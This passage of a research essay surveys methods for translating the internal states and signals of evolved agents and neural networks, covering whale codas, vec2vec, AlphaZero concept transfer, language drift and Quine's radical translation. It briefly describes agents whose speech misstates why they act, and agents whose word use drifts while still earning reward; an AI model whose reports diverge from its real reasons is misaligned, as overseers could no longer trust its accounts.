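|T| roughly measures how many different texts the source language contains, and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators. Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to specify any candidate, that α is 0.1 and that δ is 0.01. To guarantee an error of 10% or less, a researcher would need about 420,000 messages from a language with at least 6.7 million possible texts. A realistic translator is far more complicated. At one bit for each of 5 billion parameters, the size of a multilingual model that Goldwasser and colleagues mention, the same formula asks for about 2 trillion messages.

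The theorem requires these figures for its guarantee, so translation might work with fewer. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of candidate translators, no method could do better by more than a constant factor.

The theory's most surprising conclusion is that richer languages are easier to translate, because a wrong translator has more opportunities to produce something implausible. Tests on artificial data confirmed this. One test matched languages with up to nine things to a language with ten. With nine, there are already about 3.6 million possible matchings. The theory doesn't account for computing time, so it may guarantee that the recordings are enough to identify an accurate translator without providing a practical way to find it.

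This conclusion implies that the codes of most existing evolved agents could be translated only with help from the situations in which the agents use them. A code with ten signals that agents send one at a time has only ten possible texts, and the earlier code, with "ba" for the brighter object and "du" for the darker one, has only two. With so few texts, the second bound exceeds 100% whatever the other values are.

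Translating a richer evolved language would still require a suitable prior. A language model trained on descriptions of Earth might assign a very low probability to "my child appeared in the cell behind me", although this is an ordinary event in the Beach world of Bejjani and colleagues. The prior would then favour a wrong translation. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest giving the language model a description of the source's surroundings. Designers of an artificial world are in a better position to do this than whale researchers, because they wrote its rules. Some knowledge from Earth would also still apply, such as the fact that an agent can die only once.

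The assumption of a fluent mermaid is harder to satisfy. She could at least translate "good place to have behind me" with a long description. But an agent's internal state may be a tangle of processes with no stable meaning, in which case there is no correct translation for the method to find.

### Evidence from whales, finches and dolphins

Goldwasser and colleagues developed their theory with Project CETI, an organisation that studies sperm whales off Dominica. The whales exchange codas, short sequences of clicks. The evidence so far concerns two of the theory's requirements, a complex language and plenty of data, but no one has yet used the theory to translate a coda.

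The results on complexity are encouraging. According to Infobae's *El mar habla* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2024 that sperm whale codas vary in rhythm, tempo, small adjustments of timing and extra clicks. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels* that codas also come in two sound qualities, which they label a and i after human vowels. The i codas are either short or long, like vowels in some human languages. When the first or last click of a coda differs in quality from the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda, much as adjacent sounds blend in speech.

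These findings describe the structure of codas but not their meaning. Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that the meanings of codas "have not been established", according to a Gizmodo article reposted on SoylentNews. They hope to understand and use about 20 whale expressions by 2031, according to the same article. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), a paper from October, still lists finding out what codas encode as a goal. It works on improving numerical representations of codas, not on translating them.

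Data is much scarcer. The 2024 study used almost 9,000 recordings from a decade of work and identified 156 distinct codas. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026) analysed 1,952 codas from 63 publicly available recordings. Both datasets are far smaller than the 420,000 messages in the example above, though they are hard to compare directly because nobody knows whether a coda is more like a sentence, a word or a single sound.

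How often each coda occurs wouldn't help much either. Under a coarser classification with about 22 types of coda, the two most common make up roughly two-thirds of recordings (Maier 2026, *Listening to the Deep*). The other 20 average less than 2% each, so many of them could easily have similar frequencies.

Researchers have made more progress on meaning by observing what animals do. Julie Elie won a prize in 2026 for identifying 11 core zebra finch calls and their meanings after more than 15 years of work, according to The Indian Express article *Researcher wins $1,00,000 prize for decoding Zebra Finch calls using AI*. She sorted the calls by the situations in which birds made them, then used machine learning to determine how the sounds carried the information.

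Elie also tested her interpretation on the birds. Mail.ru's *Ученая из США получила $100 тысяч за расшифровку пения птиц* describes an experiment in which finches pressed a button to hear calls, some of which came with seeds as a reward. The birds learned to skip the unrewarded calls. When they made mistakes, they mostly confused calls with the same meaning rather than calls that sounded alike. This suggests her categories are close to the birds' own.

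The 2025 Coller Dolittle Prize went to Laela Sayigh's team for work on dolphin whistles. In experiments, wild dolphins tended to swim away from one whistle, so the team interpreted it as an alarm, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Объявлен первый лауреат премии "Коллера Дулиттла" за работы по языкам животных*. Another whistle, which dolphins make in unfamiliar situations, seemed to work like a question.

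Both results relied on situations that people could observe and responses that they could test, not on matching an animal's signals to the structure of English. They support studying signals in context, but leave the theory itself untested on animals. An evolved agent would be easier to study this way, because researchers can record every situation and repeat any experiment exactly.

### Translating between the internal states of two networks

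Matching structure has worked best between neural networks that already have a lot in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between text embeddings from different models. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give the same text completely different numbers, which makes comparing their lists directly useless.

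Their method, vec2vec, takes a large collection of embeddings from each model. The collections come from different texts, so no embedding has a partner on the other side. A network learns to convert embeddings from each model into a shared set of numbers and from there into the other model's embeddings. Training rewards it for meeting four conditions:

- A second network, which tries to tell converted embeddings from real ones, should fail.
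- An embedding converted into the shared numbers and back into its own model's should come out unchanged.
- An embedding converted into the other model's numbers and back should also come out unchanged.
- Two texts that were similar before conversion should be equally similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested 20 combinations of source and target model on 65,536 texts, in batches of 8,192. Between 82% and 100% of the time, the converted embedding was closer to the target model's embedding of the correct text than to its embedding of any other text in the batch. Each part of the training was necessary. For example, when they removed the condition on similarity, the success rate for one pair fell from 91% to zero.

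Results were less reliable for text unlike the training data, which came from a collection of questions and answers based on Wikipedia. On medical records, success ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. For translation between ordinary text models and CLIP, which had also learned from pictures, the range was 0% to 72%, although the test used only text.

The method needs a lot of data, but not an impossible amount. For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues kept a million embeddings on one side and reduced the number on the other:

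| Embeddings from the first model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) presents a later version that uses simpler, linear transformations.

Jha and colleagues see their results as support for a stronger form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality. But they claim only that translation is possible between networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input. An evolved agent and a text model share neither. The agent's network turns sensor readings into actions that help the agent survive, while the text model turns sentences into numbers that reflect their meaning.

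Two agents that evolved separately in the same world are better candidates. They have the same sensors and have to survive under the same conditions, and a simulator can easily record their internal states a million times. But Möller and Polani's agents formed different classes even with identical bodies, so matching their structure might fail too. Even a successful translation would help people only if they already understood one of the agents. Jha and colleagues extracted information from translated embeddings, including the contents of some emails, because they had tools that already worked on the target model.

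Geometry can be ambiguous too, just as frequency can. In the earlier example of a network with two neurons, fruit, water and thorn bushes produced the states (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which form an equilateral triangle. If another agent's states formed a triangle of the same shape, all six ways of matching the corners would preserve the distances. If both agents saw fruit most often, and water and thorn bushes equally often, frequency could identify the fruit corner but not distinguish the other two.

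### Matching what happens after each action

An agent's actions provide another kind of structure, which De Blanc (2011) uses for a different purpose in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, such as atoms. When the agent adopts a better model that has no atoms, it has to translate its goal into the new model before it can pursue that goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

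His method applies to models with a limited number of states. Each model specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what the agent's sensors would detect in each state. A mapping φ converts states of the new model into states of the old one, and a second mapping, φ⁻¹, converts them back. The mappings may give probabilities where no single state fits.

To test a mapping, start in a state of the new model, convert it to the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and convert the prediction back. This should give the same answer as the new model does directly:

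φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁ for every action

T₀ and T₁ are the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models. The converted states should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, repeats the measurements in the other direction, and searches for the mappings with the smallest total divergence.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping from ten runs of the search was:

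| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about one half |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor matches the right end of the old one, so the agent keeps a sensible goal. The middle cell has no exact equivalent, so the mapping divides it between two cells.

De Blanc assumes that both models describe the same reality and use the same actions and sensor readings. Without a known correspondence between the actions, a mapping that reversed the corridor's cells, swapped "left" with "right" and swapped the readings for the two ends would fit as well as the correct one, but it would send the agent to the wrong end.

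The designers of a simulated world can meet much of this requirement. They know what every action does and what every sensor measures. They can also attach human descriptions to the simulator's states and use it as an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. De Blanc didn't propose this use, but his method could in principle match an agent's internal states to those descriptions.

However, the agent also needs a model to match. A Beach agent's network has no memory and predicts nothing, so it contains nothing that would serve as T₁. The agents of Lu and colleagues carry a memory from one step to the next. A researcher could record how that memory changes after each action and build a table of transitions. This table might reflect the agent's habits as well as the world, because the agent chooses its actions. Forcing it to take other actions would help separate the two.

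De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. An agent with 20 memory units, each either on or off, has about a million possible memory states, so a full table for one action would have about a trillion entries. A researcher would first have to group the states, and a poor grouping could combine states that differ in ways that matter to the agent.

Even a successful mapping might match a memory state for "good place to have behind me" to thousands of simulator states rather than to a word. Someone would still have to describe what those states had in common, as with the features that an autoencoder finds.

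## Teaching people and agents a common language

Even a good translation leaves both sides with the concepts they already had. If no short human phrase fits one of an agent's categories, people need a long description every time the category comes up. Instead, people can learn some of the agent's concepts, the agent can learn some human concepts, or the two can develop a shared vocabulary.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

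The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

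They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal state. The direction is a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each value in a layer of the network. To find one, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that it considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the network's state at some move in the chosen line and z⁻ is its state at the same move in the rejected line, they look for

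the v with the smallest Σ |vᵢ| for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move

The product v · z multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping Σ |vᵢ| small sets most entries to zero, which leaves out parts of the network that don't matter. For example, if the state is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the chosen line and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) in the rejected one, the direction (1, 0, 0) separates them, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to rule that out.)

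When AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them could have been arbitrary. They also compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, which made v less likely to mix unrelated concepts.

All the positions came from AlphaZero's own games. To find difficult ones, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

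Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. It practised imitating the final version on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Students that practised on a concept's positions improved faster than those that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

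The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's states in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced its direction more closely than the human patterns did, for every number of patterns they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. But the filter measures novelty only against positions from human games, and strong players may know ideas that they rarely get to use.

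### What the grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the work, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

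| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the cover around the opponent's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four new ones afterwards.

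Another concept involved using extra space to make up for having fewer pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because that move seemed to let the opponent stay a pawn ahead.

The gains are encouraging, but all four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. Some of the improvement could have come from learning to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they argue that players this strong look for unobvious moves anyway. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

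Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly, and they warn that their descriptions may oversimplify. If the gains are real, people can start to use a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words.

### Why chess is an easy case

Before the teaching started, the players and AlphaZero could already see the same board and knew the same rules. The researchers could present an example as a position and a sequence of moves, so they needed no new language. They could also check each answer against the choice of AlphaZero, which was known to be the stronger player.

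The new concepts were probably also close to familiar ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero formed during training. A grandmaster already knows how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces, and only has to learn an unfamiliar way of combining them.

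Some of the remaining differences come from the players' circumstances. AlphaZero's training did not penalise slow wins, so it may choose a long plan where a tired person would simplify the game. People also sometimes complicate a drawn position, hoping their opponent will make a mistake, while AlphaZero was trained against an opponent as good as itself.

An evolved agent would be harder to learn from. The Beach agents of Bejjani and colleagues do not use search, so they produce no rejected plans to compare with the chosen ones. A researcher could rerun the world from a saved moment with different actions and see which led to the most offspring. But that would show what was good for the agent, which the agent itself may not distinguish.

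The same kind of lesson might still work. A person could look at an agent's sensor readings, predict its next action, see what it did, and try new cases. With enough practice, they might learn to recognise a "good place to have behind me". But the lesson would fail if the agent used no consistent category.

### New words for machine concepts

Once people have learned a concept, they need a way to refer to it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

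Suppose people use the word "gavo" for anything that the one-bit controller in the four-object world approaches. At first the word only abbreviates "fruit or water". It becomes more useful if the controller approaches water only when the agent is thirsty, because people can then say "the pool stopped being a gavo once the agent had drunk". They can also combine the word with ordinary ones, as in "the nearest gavo" or "no gavos to the north".

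Hewitt and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar word also helps prevent misunderstandings. Researchers found a single value in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar label makes it easy to assume that the value matches what people mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind people that it may not. Similarly, calling the controller's category "food" would hide that it includes water.

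A new word also needs a useful level of detail. A word for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table would almost never apply, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little.

Hewitt and colleagues added words to Gemma, a language model, to show how a machine could learn such a word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained only the numbers for the new words, using pairs of better and worse responses, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt contains none of the new words.

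One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for long answers. Unmodified Gemma never met the length requirement on the test questions, but with the new word it often did. Another word was meant to produce more varied answers. When the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave only about a 20% chance of producing a randomly chosen number from that range. The new word raised that chance substantially.

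These two words taught the model something people wanted, while a third was meant to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five, and the researchers trained the word on the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they then asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. One of the "extremely not" good answers was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often among the answers Gemma had scored lowest.

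The difference in scores is modest. It shows that the model can use the word, but not that people have understood it. The people in this experiment still had to work out what the answers had in common by reading them.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be able to express any new concept, but they consider this impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat". They also doubt that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve, because machines that outperform people are likely to have more concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero seems to.

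This method needs a language model because the new word has to fit into sentences the model can already process. An evolved agent doesn't process sentences, so for now only the people studying it could use a word like "gavo".

### Putting human data into the agent's world

The agent can also do the learning. One way to arrange this is to use human data to generate the AI's environments, as Clune suggests. For example, a designer could put written signs or recordings of human speech into a simulated world.

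However, an agent can respond to human words without having the human concepts behind them. Suppose the objects in the four-object world come in closed boxes with English labels. An agent has to read the labels to know which boxes to approach, so selection favours reading. But a one-bit controller does best if it treats "fruit" and "water" as one word and "thorn bush" and "rock" as another, so it would learn to read the labels without learning to tell fruit from water.

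For the difference between two words to matter to an agent, designers would have to build a world in which it gains from responding to them differently. If the agent had to carry the fruit box home but drink from the water box on the spot, it would lose fitness by treating "fruit" and "water" as the same word.

### Whether human examples should come first

Agents can also learn a language from examples of people using it, and they can practise with one another (self-play), which needs no further human effort. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learning from human examples or self-play should come first.

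In the first of two games, a speaker described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener had to reconstruct it. The language to learn was artificial, with one word for each value. In the second game, a speaker described a photograph in English, and the listener had to pick it out of ten. The aim in both games was a listener that could understand an expert speaker.

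The listeners learned most efficiently when they received all the examples before any self-play. Lowe and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common plan in the field of letting agents invent a language and then translating it into a human one.

They give three reasons. Inventing a language is difficult because signals and responses have to develop together. The invented languages also tend to be very different from human ones. Finally, examples given after self-play correct only the words they cover, leaving the other words in conflict with the corrected ones.

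The four-object world shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose agents have invented "ba" for fruit, "du" for water, "ki" for thorn bushes and "mo" for rocks, but people use "du" for fruit. If people teach the agents only that one word, "ba" and "du" will both mean fruit, and no word will be left for water. If the agents learn "du" before they invent anything, they can use self-play to assign the other three words to the other three objects without a conflict.

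Self-play could still assign those three words in six ways, only one of which might match human usage. It can assign an untaught word correctly only if something else in the task or the language limits the choice. In this example, people would have to teach three of the four words before the last one followed automatically.

Lowe and colleagues also tested an unusually favourable version of the second approach, giving a learner 50 ready-made languages with the same structure as the target but different words. The learner still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as one trained on groups that had received their examples first.

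In the photograph game, though, alternating between examples and self-play worked much better than one round of examples followed by self-play. A round of self-play usually made the listener temporarily worse at English, but the next round of examples more than made up for the loss. Training 50 pairs of agents separately and combining what they had learned into one agent improved the results further.

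These agents were neural networks trained by adjusting their weights, and neither game lasted more than one exchange. If the result carries over, agents that have already evolved a code, such as those in NoiseWorld, would learn a human language poorly. Designers who want to talk to a population would do better to introduce human words before it develops its own signals.

### How agents drift away from human language

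The temporary losses in the photograph game are a mild case of language drift, in which agents that have learned a human language gradually stop using it as people do. Researchers commonly train agents in two stages, first to produce human sentences by learning from a large collection of text, and then to score well on a task. According to *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), drift arises in the second stage.

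Suppose two agents have learned the English words for the four objects. One sees an object and names it, and the other decides whether to approach. Both would get the full reward even if the first agent began saying "water" for both fruit and water, and "rock" for both thorn bushes and rocks. A person listening would still hear English, but "water" would be correct only half the time.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) examines drift in a translation game, where researchers can compare the input sentence, the intermediate message and the output sentence. Agents trained only for success produced repetitive messages. Rewarding them for sentences to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meaning, and the agents then overused common grammatical words. The proposed remedy is to also tie the messages to pictures,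 so that they have to match something outside the game.

Drift can also affect how agents use sentences in context. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls this pragmatic drift and describes it as the most severe kind. A speaker and listener that learn together can develop habits that suit only each other. The method that worked best with human partners let a trained language model propose several sentences and used the reward only to choose among them. This method depends on the model proposing suitable sentences, so it would do poorly with a more general model whose proposals were less closely tied to what the speaker saw.

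In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead copy an agent, train the copy to do better at the task, and have the original imitate examples that the copy produces. They then repeat the process with the improved original. This reduced language drift and improved task performance in both a simple signalling game and a translation game.

An evolving population's use of words could drift in the same way. If agents gain only from coordinating with one another, a mutation that changes how they use a human word can spread as long as listeners adapt to it. Regular contact with people would slow this drift only if agents that people misunderstood left fewer offspring.

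### What human language costs

Training an agent on human words gives it some of its designers' categories, so it is no longer ontology-free. It may be easier to talk to, but we can learn less from it about what concepts minds form without human ones. Clune hoped to learn this, among other things, from alien intelligences.

Teaching an agent to speak also does not ensure that it acts on the concepts it speaks about. Suppose a designer adds a second output to the agent in the four-object world and trains that output to name whatever the sensors detect. The agent correctly says "plant" beside both a thorn bush and a fruit, but the one-bit controller still determines every movement, and it distinguishes only what to approach from what to avoid. The agent can therefore describe objects accurately without honestly reporting why it acts as it does.

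Language can affect behaviour when the two share internal states. In work by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, foraging agents that had to report their position during training did better in large arenas than agents that did not have to report it. Steels's agents came to prefer categories that they had named successfully. Designers could encourage this by having speech and action share as much of the network as possible, but agents might still evolve shortcuts that bypass the words.

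### Naming games between people and machines

The remaining approach is to treat neither side's vocabulary as correct. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), people and a computer program invented names together in a version of the naming game that Steels's agents played.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of 69, excluding those who were inactive or did not follow the instructions. Each person worked with the program to sort ten pictures of notched circles into up to three categories, named A, B and C. The circles came from three overlapping groups, which neither partner knew. The person saw each circle in grey, with its brightness, size and notch angle. The program received the circle's brightness and colour as numbers. Neither partner could sort the circles accurately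 alone.

The two partners took turns as speaker and listener. The speaker proposed a name for a circle that both were attending to, and the listener accepted or rejected the name. Each pair did this 200 times, and the session took 90 to 120 minutes.

In one group, the program decided whether to accept a name with a rule from statistics called Metropolis-Hastings:

probability of accepting = min(1, P(c | proposed name) / P(c | current name))

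Here c is the category the listener has privately put the object in. P(c | name) is the listener's estimate so far of how often objects with that name belong to c.

For example, suppose the listener has put a circle in its "dark" category and has learned that 20% of the circles called A are dark and 80% of those called B are. If its current name for the circle is B and the speaker proposes A, it accepts with probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If its current name is A and the speaker proposes B, it always accepts.

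This rule combines what the two partners know. If the speaker, judging by its own observations, proposes A 60% of the time and B 40%, the listener will end up using B about 73% of the time. Someone who could see both partners' evidence would calculate the same probability for B:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

A listener that accepted every proposal would use B only 40% of the time, like the speaker. One that rejected every proposal would learn nothing from its partner. Okumura and colleagues tested both kinds of program with the other two groups.

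The table shows how well the computer's names and the person's categories matched the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the computer's final names agreed with the names that both partners' evidence would support.

| Program's rule | Computer's names, start | Computer's names, end | Person's categories, start | Person's categories, end | Agreement with joint evidence |
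|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Always accept | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Always reject | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The strongest result, in the last column, is that both programs that accepted names from people agreed with the joint evidence much more closely than the program that rejected them all. The difference between the Metropolis-Hastings program and the one that always accepted was too small to rule out chance. Always accepting may have worked so well because people in the second group could still judge the program's proposals. The differences between the groups in people's own categories were also too small to rule out chance.

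The program's private categories matched the true groups about equally well in all three conditions, so the pooled information was mainly in the names. Two partners can therefore share a useful vocabulary while each keeps its own categories. The names could also reflect differences that neither partner could see alone, much like the concept "centre" in Burgos and Polani's experiment.

People behaved roughly as the rule predicts, although nobody had told them about it. On average, they accepted about 20% of proposals when the rule gave an acceptance probability of zero and 85% when it gave a probability of one. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment with pairs of people, found that the rule predicted acceptances better than four simpler alternatives.

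The language was very small, with three names for ten simple pictures. Okumura and colleagues say their results do not show that people and machines would come to share goals or values. The game also told both partners which circle they were discussing, but a person naming things with an evolved agent would first have to find out what the agent was responding to.

The agent would also have to change its names during its life. The Beach agents can't, and NoiseWorld's robots can change their code only over generations. People could instead choose which agents reproduce based on how well they play the game, as visitors to Picbreeder chose pictures. But the pairs in this experiment made only about two namings a minute. At that rate, two million namings, one for each time step of a Beach run, would take a person nearly two years without a break.

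## How to tell whether a translation is right

Translators of human languages can ask a bilingual person to check their work, but nobody is fluent in an evolved population's code, and the agents can't comment on a translation. It has to be checked against what the agents do, what was around them at the time and what happened inside their networks. Philosophers have argued since 1960 about whether evidence like this can single out one correct translation.

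### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who has to translate the language of an isolated people without an interpreter. Quine calls this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist cannot confirm the guess by listening alone. Suppose the language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", and people say only one of them at a time. The linguist would hear each word on different occasions and might never notice that "animal" also applies to rabbits. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the answer is yes or no. The linguist doesn't know the words for yes and no either, but can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and the word they usually reply with is probably "yes".

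The linguist also needs to know that the rabbit caused the answer. Someone who believes a neighbour is away tracking a giraffe will agree all day with a sentence that says so, whatever is in front of them. Quine therefore compares the answers before and after the rabbit appears. A sentence's stimulus meaning is everything a person could sense that would prompt a yes, together with everything that would prompt a no.

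Simulated agents don't answer questions, but their designers can test a translation in other ways. They can rerun the same moment with and without the rabbit, which is a cleaner comparison than any linguist could make. If an agent's network scores every possible signal before sending one, as the speakers' networks do in Toquebiau and colleagues' work, the designers can also read the scores of the signals it didn't send. They might find that the scores for "animal" and "rabbit" rise together.

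Even a complete stimulus meaning doesn't settle what a word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in its life, so "gavagai" might refer to rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "the same". The same answers would show that gavagais are rabbits if the local expression means "is the same as", but that they are rabbit stages if it means "is a stage of the same animal as".

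Quine argues that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers say or would ever say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the thesis implies there is "no fact of the matter" about which translation is correct, not just too little evidence to decide. Quine admits that he can't produce two such manuals for a real language, because writing the second would mean repeating the whole project. Dolan (1967) objected that the thesis does not follow from the analysis Quine offers for it.

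Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate poses little problem for translating most existing evolved codes. Quine thinks that translations can diverge less when a sentence depends directly on what is happening at the time, and that plain observation reports involve only the ordinary uncertainty of science. A code with few signals, sent one at a time in response to the agent's surroundings, consists almost entirely of such reports. It has no expression for "the same" that a translator could interpret in two ways.

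A richer evolved language would be more exposed to Quine's objection that there is no uniquely correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory predicts that richer languages are easier to translate, but it assumes that a correct translation exists.

Quine also deliberately ignores evidence from deep inside a speaker's head. He says that looking there would be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he is interested in the usage that a community shares and not in one person's wiring. With an evolved agent, people want to understand the wiring too, and it can be evidence against some translations. For example, a Beach agent's network has no memory, so none of its states could mean "the same rabbit as before". If another agent's network held one state steady while a rabbit passed behind a bush and came out again, "rabbit" would be a more natural translation of that state than "rabbit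 stage". A follower of Quine could reply that the state might stand for a series of linked stages, but that translation would lead to the same predictions as "rabbit".

### Davidson and languages nobody could translate

In Quine's puzzle there are too many translations. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) considers the opposite possibility, a language that can't be translated at all, and argues that the idea of such a language makes no sense.

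Davidson believes that if we can't interpret an activity at all, we have no evidence that it is language, but he thinks this claim needs support, so he turns to the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright intends to present themselves as believing it. We could hardly credit anyone with such a specific belief unless we could translate their words. Evidence that a creature is speaking is therefore hard to separate from evidence that we can understand it.

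Davidson anticipates the objection that we might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though Plutonian is too different from English for us to translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. We would have only their word for it, which we might have mistranslated. The same question applies to a language model's supposed translations of an evolved agent's code. The model's sentences are easy to read, but that doesn't show that they translate the code.

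Davidson's argument doesn't apply to most existing evolved agents. A NoiseWorld robot uses an equation to calculate a number from its position and sends it. Nothing suggests that the robot believes anything or intends to present itself as believing it, so by Davidson's standard it isn't speaking. His argument therefore doesn't show whether its signals can be translated. An observer could, however, work out one early robot's latitude from its signal. This is translation in a weaker sense, which preserves information but makes no claim about beliefs.

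Davidson's method of interpretation has the same limit. An interpreter doesn't know at first what a speaker means or believes, and needs each to work out the other. Someone who says "gavagai" on seeing a hare might mean "rabbit" and be mistaken, or mean "rabbit or hare" and be right. In 1973, Davidson developed the principle of charity as a solution. The interpreter assumes that speakers are right about most things and looks for the translation that makes them right.

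Assuming that a speaker is mostly right works for people because each person has many beliefs. If someone calls a hare a rabbit, the other things they say about rabbits and hares help show whether they made a mistake or use the word loosely. The one-bit controller in the four-object world makes only one distinction, so it has no larger set of beliefs that could be mostly right.

An evolved agent that could plan, remember and revise its expectations would be closer to the speakers Davidson has in mind. His argument would then make it unlikely that its whole language was untranslatable, though parts of it still might be. He treats partial failures of translation separately, and thinks we can understand such differences only against a background that both sides share.

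### Alien content and alien metasemantics

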